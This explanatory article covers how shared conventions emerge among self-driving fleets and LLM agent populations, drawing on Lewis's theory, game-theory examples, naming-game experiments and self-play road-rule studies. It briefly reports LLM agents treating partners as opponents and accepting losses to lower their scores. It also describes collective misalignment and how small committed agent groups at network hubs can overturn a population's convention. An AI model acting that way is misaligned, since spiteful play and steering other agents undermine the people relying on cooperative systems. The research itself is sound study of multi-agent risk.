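# Shared conventions among fleets of self-driving vehicles: how they form, and the safety risks of norms that machines develop among themselves

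## What is a convention between vehicles, and why do they need one?

When two driverless cars meet head-on in a street narrowed by parked cars, with room for only one to pass, one has to go first while the other waits. It hardly matters which, as long as the software in both cars settles on the same answer. Human drivers manage this with a wave, a flash of the headlights or a local habit about who gives way. Such a habit is a convention, and self-driving vehicles need conventions for the same reason people do. Engineers can write them into the software as rules, but conventions can also form without anyone writing them, as vehicles learn from repeated encounters, messages or records of past trips. Most of the safety worries concern the unwritten ones, because the people responsible for the vehicles may not know what the rule is, or that there is one.

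### Lewis's account of convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how people can share a convention they never agreed on. Language is the hard case, because people could not have agreed on what words mean before they had any words. His answer draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A coordination problem is a situation with several workable joint outcomes, in which the parties do badly if they aim at different ones. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it sustains itself because nobody gains by departing from it while the others conform. Philosophers have since revised much of the detail, but *Convention for One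 Thought* (2026) still treats the idea of an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem as the core that later work preserves.

The full definition is stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a population acts in some recurring situation is a convention when these conditions hold:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
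- everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
- if all but one conform, everyone would rather the last one did too;
- some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have earned the same preference had people followed that one instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

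Lewis's account refers to knowledge and preference, which are awkward terms for a driving program, but two criticisms of the account make it easier to apply. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticized the common-knowledge condition. Tyler Burge argued that the participants need not know that any alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thought their language was still conventional because it came about by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with about the same effort. Similarly, a trained driving program follows one rule and may contain no representation of any other, though a second training run might have produced the opposite rule.

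A convention between vehicles can be defined as a regular way of acting that each vehicle follows because it expects the others to follow it, where another way would also have worked. "Expects" here can mean simply that the program's choice works only because the others act predictably. The vehicles involved are often a fleet, meaning those that one operator runs on the same or closely related driving software. An important difference between fleets and human populations is that a software update can change a habit in thousands of cars overnight.

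A norm is a convention that participants also treat as expected, so that departures bring a penalty or a correction. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach or distrust anyone they see breaking one. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in principle keep up a convention without ever enforcing it. Unenforced conventions are quite ordinary among vehicles. If cars going down a hill always wait for the one coming up, they have a convention. It becomes a norm if a car that pushes through is penalized, for example because other cars stop making room for it or because the training process lowers its score.

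Research on software agents often uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably, according to *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), which itself uses "norm" for behaviour that nobody punishes. The paper also reports a common criterion, due to James Kittock, by which a norm has emerged once at least 90% of agents have converged on the same action. This criterion is less demanding than Lewis's and leaves out expectations. The paper more usefully distinguishes the prescriptive approach, in which a central authority specifies how agents should behave, from the emergent approach, in which conventions come out of the agents' interactions.

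### Who yields, and what a signal means

Some conventions settle what to do, such as which car yields, and others settle what a signal means. A flash of the headlights could mean "go ahead" or "I am coming through". Either meaning would work if every vehicle used it, but a flash that means different things to different vehicles is worse than no signal.

Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication usually runs over radio, and committees have already fixed the meanings of many messages. *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2017) describes two standards. One is a dictionary from SAE, the American engineering society, that defines message types such as intersection collision warnings and emergency-vehicle alerts. The other is the European Cooperative Awareness Message, which a vehicle uses to report its position, motion and attributes to those around it.

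Agreeing on what messages mean does not settle which vehicle yields. Loke gives the example of an ambulance that broadcasts its approach. Even if every car nearby interprets the message the same way, each still has to work out where to move so that together they open a path, and two cars that pick the same gap can block the road. A protocol adds rules for which messages may be sent, in what order, and what each commits the sender to. At one of the experimental junctions in Loke's review, an approaching car requests a reservation, and the junction's controller confirms it and recommends a speed profile for the crossing. The confirmation is useful only if the car keeps to its slot. Loke imagines vehicles carrying separate protocols for merging, roundabouts, overtaking and giving way.

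### The narrow street as a game

Suppose each car in the opening scene can either go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes scores 2 and the car that waits scores 1, because it gets through a little later. If both wait, nobody moves and both score 0. If both go, each scores −10, which can represent anything from an emergency stop to a crash. The scores are invented for illustration.

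| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Car A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

(In each cell, A's score comes first.)

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose A goes and B waits. If A switched to waiting, its payoff would drop from 2 to 0, and if B switched to going, its payoff would drop from 1 to −10, so neither gains by switching. By symmetry, it is also an equilibrium for B to go and A to wait. Both outcomes also pass Lewis's further test that neither car would be better off if the other changed its choice.

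That last property separates the narrow street from the better-known game of Chicken, in which a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too. On the narrow street, if both cars yield, they are stuck. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, describes two drivers nearing a crossroads whose outcomes rank in the same order: one slowing down is best, both slowing down is worse for each because priority is still unsettled, and both keeping their speed is worst. He classes this as what game theorists call a leader game. Each car would rather be the one that goes, but this small conflict of interest is over a single point, and both cars lose far more if they fail to coordinate.

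There are two good outcomes, and nothing in the table favors one over the other. If the cars run identical software and can observe no difference between their situations, the software cannot make one go and the other wait. It can only have each car choose at random, with the same probability *p* of going. A car that goes scores −10 if the other also goes and 2 if the other waits, for an average of 2 − 12*p*. A car that waits scores 1 if the other goes and 0 if the other also waits, for an average of *p*. In equilibrium the two averages must be equal, because otherwise a car would always make the better choice. Setting 2 − 12*p* = *p* gives *p* = 2/13, or about 15%.

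Both cars wait with probability (11/13)², about 72% of the time, and both go with probability (2/13)², about 2.4% of the time. One car passes while the other holds back in only the remaining 26% or so of encounters. The average score is 2/13, barely above zero. Setting *p* to 3/26, the value that maximises the cars' average score, raises that score only from 0.15 to 0.17. Repeated draws do not solve the problem either, because if the cars drew again with the same odds each time both had waited, one encounter in twelve would end with both going.

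A stronger aversion to crashing makes the deadlock worse. If the score for both going is −100, each car's equilibrium probability of going falls to 2/103. Crashes become much rarer, but both cars now wait about 96% of the time, because caution doesn't determine which car should go and which should wait.

### A cue that both cars can see

The cars need some difference between them that both can observe. Suppose the street slopes, and both follow the rule "the car going uphill has priority". The uphill car goes and scores 2, the downhill car waits and scores 1, and neither gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it. The rule prevents both the deadlock and the crash. A car that is going uphill half the time averages 1.5, about ten times what it got from randomising, and even the car that waits does better than before.

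The slope works because it lets each car base its choice on something the other car also uses, and it need not change the scores to do this. Robert Aumann generalised equilibrium in 1974 to cover such cases, and game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of traffic lights, which let drivers on crossing roads match their choices to a common signal, even though a red light does not physically stop anyone. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have argued that conventions in general are best understood as correlated equilibria.

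"Downhill goes first" would have worked just as well by the numbers in the table, and so would a rule favouring the car that arrived first or the one heading north. The choice of rule is only partly arbitrary, though, because the table leaves out practical differences between the rules. A heavy vehicle may struggle to restart on a steep slope, which is a reason to let the uphill one keep moving. Some cues are also harder to use. Slope is no help on a flat street, and "whoever arrived first" fails when two cars arrive within a fraction of a second of each other and their sensors disagree about the order. Several philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman tie it to how likely a solution is to arise and then to last. On that view "uphill first" is less arbitrary than "northbound first", though both are still conventions.

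Suppose only half the cars share a convention, so that one car follows "uphill first" and the other follows "downhill first". Both cars go when the first is heading uphill, and both wait when it is heading downhill. If the two cases are equally common, the average score is −5, far below what the cars would get by randomising without a convention.

### How software acquires a convention

An engineer can write "uphill first" into the code or let the rule emerge from training. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The program observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The learned rule that turns what a vehicle observes into what it does is called a policy. Abeywickrama and colleagues set up a British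 example in these terms, with a self-driving car waiting to turn left out of a side road. The observation consists of the car's role (turning, or already on the main road), the distance between the two vehicles and their speeds. The actions are go and yield. The reward depends on what both vehicles do, and it can be good, bad or middling, since some combinations are safe but slower than necessary. The designers choose the rewards but leave the training to determine which car yields and at what distance.

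In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other vehicles it meets, so its partners improve as it does. This costs little and requires no recordings of human drivers. In the narrow street, self-play runs into the 2/13 problem if there is no visible difference between the cars. If the policy can observe the slope, training may well settle on a rule, but which rule could depend on little more than the random numbers it started from. If the uphill car happens to go slightly more often early on, waiting becomes the better choice for the downhill car, which makes going safer for the uphill car, and the pattern reinforces itself. A second run could settle on the opposite rule. Each policy would then look faultless when tested against its own copies, even though the two rules conflict.

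A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop: a program describes the situation in words, the model writes a decision or a message, the program carries it out, and the next description includes the outcome, often with notes from earlier encounters. Producing text takes time, so the model is better suited to choosing a manoeuvre than to steering or emergency braking. Its conventions can come from its instructions, from the highway codes and driving advice in its training text, or from what other agents have written to it. People can read the agents' messages, which is an advantage over a policy made only of numbers, but a message may not mean the same thing to the agents as it does to a human reader. Language alone also does not remove the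 symmetry between vehicles, since two copies of one model with the same instructions may both write "after you".

### Driverless fleets in late 2026

These encounters are becoming more common. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was in 14 cities in early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 20 October it had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

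Most of the robotaxis a Waymo car meets are probably other Waymos, but that is less certain in Austin, Texas. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an item on a Chinese news portal, puts about 250 Waymo cars there, alongside robotaxis from Amazon's Zoox, which arrived in March 2026, and Tesla's Cybercab, which opened to the public on 4 September. In October, one car from each company got stuck facing the others in Austin. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) describes the encounter as the first three-way showdown on film.

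凤凰网 reports that each car decides from its own sensors and algorithms and cannot communicate or coordinate with another company's vehicles. The item cites no engineer or technical document for this, so it is weak evidence, though it is a plausible account of the standoff. The American and European standard messages that Loke describes are years old, so a lack of standards is not the obstacle. Without a radio link, a car can still respond to the other car's movements. Creeping forward can mean "I am going" and backing up can mean "you go", but only if both companies' software interprets them that way.

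## How can a convention form when nobody chooses it?

The three robotaxis that blocked each other in Austin had no shared rule for who should move. If their software learned from such meetings, and they met often enough, they might develop a rule that no engineer wrote. Economists worked out in the 1990s how this can happen among people. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, argues that precedent saves drivers from having to get out and negotiate which side to take whenever two vehicles meet. Once most past encounters have gone one way, drivers can reasonably expect the next one to go the same way, and a driver who acts on that expectation adds another precedent.

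### Learning from a handful of past encounters

The model behind this account is called adaptive play. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, used it to show that a group can learn to coordinate with only a little rationality and without the common knowledge that Lewis's definition demanded. Different members of a population play the same coordination game again and again, and each encounter goes like this:

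1. Each player looks at *k* encounters, drawn at random from the most recent *m*.
2. It assumes that its opponent will act as the players in that sample did, in the same proportions.
3. It picks whichever action would score best on average against such an opponent.
4. Once in a while it makes a mistake and does something else.

In this model, a convention is a state in which everyone has played the same equilibrium for *m* encounters in a row. If nobody makes mistakes, the population never leaves that equilibrium, because every possible sample leads to the same reply.

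To reach a convention, the players must see only part of the record of past play. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010), a student essay that sets out Young's model, shows why with two players who each either yield or don't. If exactly one yields, that player scores 1 and the other √2. Otherwise both score 0. Suppose both players study the complete record, and in every past round either both yielded or neither did. Each sees that the other has always done the same as it did, so they draw the same conclusion, act alike and fail again, forever. A fleet whose cars all learned from one complete log would have the same problem, unless the cars could also act on some visible difference such as the slope of the street.

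The tie can break because each player sees only a sample of past encounters. By chance, one player may draw encounters in which others mostly yielded, so it goes, while its opponent draws encounters in which others mostly went, so it yields. If this happens enough times in a row, the record contains only that pattern, and every later sample leads players to repeat it. Suppose that, wherever the population starts, the chance of reaching a convention within some fixed number of encounters is at least some positive *p*. The chance of still having no convention after *r* such stretches is then at most (1 − *p*)ʳ, which shrinks towards zero as *r* grows. Young's proof covers games in which best replies cannot cycle indefinitely.

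### Two ways of merging

If cars make no mistakes, the convention that forms depends on the early encounters. Mistakes change this. Suppose cars joining a motorway could follow either of two conventions. Under A, cars zip together at speed with short gaps. Under B, the joining car waits for a long gap. When an A car meets a B car, the B car doesn't make room, so the A car has to brake hard and scores 0. The B car loses only a little time and scores 2. As before, the scores are invented.

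| | Other car follows A | Other car follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car follows A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Car follows B** | 2 | 3 |

(Each cell gives the score of the car on the left.)

Both conventions are equilibria, and A is better for everyone. Let *q* be the share of other cars that follow A. A car averages 4*q* if it follows A and 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − *q* if it follows B. It therefore does better with A only if 4*q* > 3 − *q*, which means more than 60% of the other cars must follow A.

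Suppose each car looks at 12 past encounters, and A is the better reply only if at least 8 of them were A. In a population that follows A, a car switches to B when its sample contains at least 5 mistaken Bs, whereas switching from B to A takes at least 8 mistaken As. If cars err independently 1% of the time, about one sample in 13 million contains at least 5 mistakes, and about one in 21 trillion contains at least 8. One car that switches to B does not convert the population, but it adds a B to the record that other cars sample, and enough early mistakes can start a cascade. Such a cascade starts far more easily in a population that follows A than in one that follows B.

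Young proved that as mistakes become very rare, a population typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium, which he called stochastically stable. In games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A car that deviates from A gets 2 instead of 4, so the product for A is 2 × 2 = 4. A car that deviates from B gets 0 instead of 3, so the product for B is 3 × 3 = 9, and B is risk-dominant. A quicker test for symmetric games like this one is to compare each convention's average payoff when the other car is equally likely to follow either. A averages 2 and B averages 2.5.

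The population can therefore settle on 3 points each when 4 were available, without any car having chosen badly given what it saw.

The two rules for the narrow street, "uphill first" and "downhill first", tie on this test. Under either rule, the car that goes would lose 2 by waiting and the car that waits would lose 11 by going, so both products are 22 and only chance can decide between the rules. A small practical difference breaks the tie. If having to start on a hill lowers the uphill car's score for waiting its turn from 1 to 0.5, the product for "downhill first" falls to 21, and "uphill first" becomes the risk-dominant rule.

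### How long is the long run?

The theorem describes where a population eventually ends up, but getting there can take a very long time. If the error rate in the merging example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the samples that could start a move away from A become about 95,000 times rarer. Cars whose software rarely errs might keep to A for longer than anyone runs the fleet. Over any period an operator cares about, the starting point probably matters more than the eventual outcome. If well over 60% of cars begin with A, A is likely to last.

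The result also depends on how error rates vary. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if error rates can differ from one situation to another, the long-run process can select any strict equilibrium. In the merging example, suppose cars err 1% of the time when everyone follows B but only 0.01% of the time when everyone follows A. B then becomes easier to upset than A, by a factor of several thousand. On a real motorway, cars seem more likely to err under A, because merging into short gaps at speed is easier to get wrong, and that would favour B even more.

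Mistakes in a fleet may not be independent either. If a software fault makes hundreds of cars misjudge the same kind of gap on the same afternoon, five mistakes are almost as likely as one. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) assumes a population large enough that no individual has much influence on the outcome, but allows for exceptions such as a village elder. A fleet operator is a much larger exception, because one update can move a whole population past the 60% mark overnight.

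Where the model does apply, it predicts long periods without change and then a sudden shift once enough people have switched, as when foot binding in China, a norm for centuries, almost disappeared within a generation. Young also expects communities that rarely interact to settle on different conventions even when their circumstances are alike. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites survey data that Young used from more than 300 Indian villages. Landowners and labourers within a village almost all divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Fleets that learn separately in different cities could diverge in the same way.

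### Learning from one's own score

Young's players watch what others do, but in the 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents that know only their own results. Under their rule, highest cumulative reward, an agent keeps its current action unless another action has earned it a larger total over its last *m* encounters. They proved that randomly paired agents following this rule in a simple coordination game will almost certainly reach a convention eventually and then keep it. Each agent that adopts an action makes that action more rewarding for the next agent that tries it.

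In the merging example, this rule also favours B. When half the cars follow each convention, a car earns an average of 2 per encounter by following A and 2.5 by following B. But agents using the rule compare total earnings rather than averages, so an action the agent has used many times has an advantage. Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) examined a similar inertia in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, which gives habit a central part in a model of how a traffic rule evolves.

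Because the rule uses total scores, its results also depend on where the scoring scale puts zero, which ought not to matter. No score in the merging table is negative, so an agent that has only used A never switches, however badly A does, because A's total can't fall below the untried B's total of zero. Subtracting 2.5 from every score leaves the equilibria unchanged, but an A follower that keeps meeting B followers then gets a negative total and switches to B. A designer's choice of scale could therefore unintentionally affect which convention forms, or whether one forms at all. Driving policies trained by self-play use more elaborate learning rules, which explore untried actions, but the same feedback operates among them.

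### Language models in the naming game

The only way to learn whether language-model agents form conventions is to run them, because they do not follow a rule that anyone wrote down. The usual test is the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995. Two agents from a population meet, each produces a name for the same thing, and they succeed if the names match. In the simplest mathematical version, each agent keeps a list of names it has heard, and one agent in each pair says a name to the other. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Simulated populations end up with a single name.

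*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports an experiment in which copies of four language models played the game: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. A standard population had 24 agents and a pool of ten names, each a single letter. At each step the program paired two agents at random. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt described a game between two players, without mentioning a population, and listed the player's last five encounters. It instructed the model to maximise the player's own points given the other's behaviour. The program shuffled the letters in each prompt so that the model could not simply favour the top of the list.

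Every model's population converged on one letter. Three of the four did so by about round 15, with each agent getting a turn or two per round on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also converged, at a similar speed, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

The two cars on the narrow street have to act differently, but they also have to follow the same rule, just as players in a naming game have to use the same name. Choosing between "uphill first" and "downhill first" is therefore a naming game, and so is choosing what a signal should mean.

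### A bias that no individual has

Some letters won far more often than others, even though every letter had the same payoff. This was partly because individual agents had preferences. When the whole alphabet was available, individual Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and their populations always settled on it. But Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that populations could favour a letter when individual agents did not. Given only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet all 40 populations settled on M.

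The bias appears in how agents respond to their first few encounters. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a name that had just succeeded, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's name. Neither habit favours a letter. By the third encounter, however, some agents had failed twice in a row, and these agents treated the letters differently. An agent that had switched from M to Q, and whose latest partner then said M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents then chose M about 56% of the time. Because M was more common, it succeeded more often, which made it more common still.

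This resembles the pull towards a risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the merging example comes from payoffs that favour B. In the naming game, however, the payoffs favour neither letter, and the bias comes from how the model responds to a mixed record. An engineer who tested a single agent with no history would not have found this bias.

The effect varied a good deal by model. For that pair, the evidence of a bias is strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude. Claude populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

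### Overturning a convention

Many mathematical models treat consensus as permanent once a population reaches it, as Baronchelli noted in *The emergence of consensus* (2018), but real customs change, sometimes quickly. To test how firmly the agents held their conventions, Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. They then looked for the smallest committed group that could get all the other agents to switch.

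| Model | Runs that settled on M, not Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. For comparison, experiments with people have found a tipping point of around 25%. The figures in the table come from ten runs per condition, and only three for Llama 3, so the exact percentages matter less than how widely they range. Developers have also long since replaced the models tested.

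Driving conventions could be easier to overturn than others because a mismatch can cause a crash. Suppose most cars on the narrow street follow "uphill first" but a committed minority insists on "downhill first". By the same arithmetic as for two cars that choose at random, an uphill car does better to wait once more than 2/13 of oncoming cars go out of turn, or 2/103 if a crash scores −100. The more heavily cars weigh a crash, the smaller the minority needed to make them give way. This calculation assumes that a car knows only how often others break the rule. A car that can see an oncoming vehicle failing to slow down can give way to that one vehicle and keep its priority against the rest.

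### From dozens of agents to thousands

Results from an experiment with 24 agents may not hold for a fleet of 4,000. Querying a language model at every encounter in a large population would cost too much, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the model with a table. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers gave the model each state once, recorded the probability that it would choose each word, and had simulated agents draw from those probabilities. The results closely matched those from live models. The study covered eleven pairs of words and four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and a newer run of Llama 3.1.

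In populations of 24 agents, interaction sometimes amplified the agents' individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had been neutral. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", even though the four models' individual tendencies were nearly identical. Similarly, two companies' cars could behave the same when tested individually, and their fleets could still form opposite conventions.

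The larger the population, the more predictable the outcome. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% in the smallest group shown to 100% in the largest. A small group can fall into line behind whichever word gets lucky early on. In a large group early luck averages out, and the slight lean in how agents reply has time to work. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large population with an equation for *x*ₖ, the share of agents in memory state *k*:

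d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term represents agents leaving state *k* as they have new encounters. The sum represents those arriving, where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Nothing in the equation is random, so the same starting shares always lead to the same result. In some cases the other word would also be stable if a population were already using it, but a population that starts with empty memories never settles on it.

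The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, Llama populations reversed the agents' individual preference only when they had at least six members. With two other pairs, small Llama populations agreed but large ones never did. A test at one population size can therefore miss a convention, or a failure to form one, that appears at another.

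A larger group may also be more likely to stay with an existing majority, even when its agents lean towards another option. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the balance of opinion in a group affects an agent's choice, in groups of 20 to 500 agents built on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the pull of the majority held steady or increased, while the agents' own lean tended to weaken. This is compatible with the naming-game results, in which large populations started with no majority and predictably settled on the option their agents leaned towards.

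### Who meets whom

In all the naming-game experiments so far, any agent could meet any other, whereas cars meet only the cars that use the same streets. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) took the tables from the group-size study and placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks in which each could meet only its neighbours.

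Populations usually took longer to agree on sparse networks. When every agent had four fixed partners, populations built on one of the Qwen models took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree as when everyone could meet. With 16 partners, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. The delay seems to occur because a cluster of neighbours settles on one word and keeps using it when the rest of the population uses another. Llama was again an exception, and for some pairs its populations agreed faster on sparse networks.

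The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winning word depended on the network. When choosing between "she" and "he", 10,000 agents always settled on "she" if any two could meet, but settled on "he" in 95% of runs if each had only four partners. So identical software can produce opposite conventions in two cities because the cars meet in different patterns, although the simulations suggest this would be uncommon.

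Position mattered much more when Passaro and colleagues added committed agents. On a network where most agents had few partners and a small number of hubs had dozens, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest partners. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in populations where everyone could meet. With Phi, the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn the favoured word was 13% on the four-partner network and 29% in the fully connected population. With Llama, the share was higher on the network, at 31% compared with 24%.

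On the street, a hub might be a car that spends its day at an airport pickup area or outside a busy depot. No published study of these games has mapped a robotaxi fleet's encounters this way, so how hub-like real fleets are remains a guess.

### Did the experimenters put the convention there?

Anagnou and Salge doubt that these experiments reveal much about the norms language models would form on their own, because the prompt supplies the rules, the rewards and the goal. Theory had long predicted that agents with such payoffs would converge, so their convergence mostly reflects the payoffs. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that reproducing an outcome in a simulation explains little if that outcome was already built into the model.

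Another problem is that language models have trained on a lot of text about game theory, and Anagnou and Salge suspect that the models recognise well-known games and play them as the literature describes. An agent that repeats a successful word and drops a failed one could be following a strategy from its training data.

Recognition can explain why agents converge, but it does little to explain which name they converge on. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the payoffs are the same for every name, so an agent could not learn from a textbook to prefer M to Q. They also repeated the experiment with reworded prompts and with random six-character strings, chosen so that agents had no initial preference, and populations still showed a collective bias. The payoffs did not guarantee sensible play either. The researchers report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes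 accepted a loss to lower the partner's score.

The objection therefore doesn't apply to the collective bias or to the large differences between models in how easily a minority can overturn a convention, since neither follows from the payoffs. The convergence is much weaker evidence about language models, although it confirms that they can sustain a convention when they have a reason to.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for what they call a norm: behaviour must become more uniform across the population, the uniformity must depend on agents being able to reward or penalise each other, and repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end differently. They judge that the original naming game passes, though only weakly on the last test because of the collective bias. Very large populations fail that test because they always settle on the same word. They call such cases "social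 scaffolding", a term that also covers the race among high-frequency trading firms to be fastest, where competition pushes every market towards the same outcome. A single outcome has an advantage for someone responsible for a fleet, because a simulation at the right scale could reveal it in advance.

How much the objection matters for vehicles depends on their software. Engineers who train a driving policy by reinforcement learning write the payoffs, including the collision penalty, so an experiment with built-in payoffs is close to the real situation. A language-model agent might instead have instructions such as "drive considerately and don't hold up traffic", with no score attached. Its training then determines what it treats as worth protecting, and the naming game cannot show what its priorities are. The experiments also gave every name the same value. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave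 unequal payoffs to later work, so it is still unknown whether a population of language-model agents would give up a habitual way of merging for one that served all of them better.

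## Which road rules emerge when cars train against copies of themselves?

Driving habits differ in value, unlike the names in the naming game, which were all equally good. Some habits prevent crashes whatever the other cars do, and cars should learn these in every training run. Others work only because the other cars share them, and cars may learn either of two opposite habits. Self-play experiments help sort road rules into these two groups because the cars start with no rules.

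### How the training works

A simulator places dozens of cars on a map and gives each a destination. Several times a second, it computes each car's observation, which consists of the car's own speed, the edges of the road, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but not their destinations. The same neural network controls every car, choosing each one's steering and acceleration from that car's observation alone. The simulator then moves the cars and gives each a reward, typically a bonus for reaching its destination and a penalty for crashing.

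A second network, called the critic, learns to predict how much reward a car will collect from a given situation. The training algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Since every car runs the same policy, training on one car's crash changes how all of them drive in the next round.

### Seven habits from a simple reward

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, tested how much a very simple reward could produce. A car scored +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and for the distance still to go. Both cars in a collision paid the same penalty, whoever caused it. No term in the reward concerned lanes, signals or priority. The cars sensed their surroundings through a simulated lidar, a laser range sensor, with a range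 of 50 metres, and the researchers could degrade it by blanking a random share of the beams. Seven habits emerged in a series of experiments:

- Cars stopped for one state of a traffic signal and went on another.
- They kept to lanes on one side of the road.
- The car that reached a junction first also left it first about 85% of the time.
- When each car could send a one-bit signal to the car behind, the signal came to indicate the sender's heading.
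- On a one-way highway, faster cars gathered on one side and slower cars on the other.
- Cars kept a safe distance from the car ahead 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in a set of recordings.
- Cars slowed for pedestrians on a crosswalk, and most stayed more than 6 metres away.

The safe distance follows from physics. A car closing on the one ahead at a relative speed of Δ*s* needs a gap of at least Δ*s*²/(2*a*), where *a* is its maximum deceleration. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the gap is 10 metres. A shorter gap leads to crashes whatever habits other drivers have, so keeping one's distance isn't a convention in Lewis's sense.

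The cars received the traffic signal as one of three numbers, with no colours attached. After training, Pal and colleagues watched each policy drive to work out which number it treated as red. The cars benefited from taking turns, but the meaning of each number was arbitrary. The side for fast traffic was also arbitrary. The faster cars settled on the right, whereas on most motorways where people drive on the right, the overtaking lane is on the left.

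Cars obeyed the signal more when their sensors were worse. A car that can see the whole junction can safely cross through a gap in traffic on red. If many of its sensor beams are missing, it can't be sure the gap is there, so the signal becomes a more useful cue. Lanes also became more distinct when the researchers blanked 25% or 50% of the beams, though at 75% training went poorly. Traffic density mattered for a similar reason. A lone car gains nothing by obeying a signal. In one experiment, a few cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, while eight cars kept to the right in two lanes.

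The experiments were small, and several fixed each car's path so that it controlled only its speed. The cars were also trained to maximise their total reward, which favours habits that keep traffic flowing. A car trained only for its own reward has less incentive to reduce queues behind other cars.

### Left or right?

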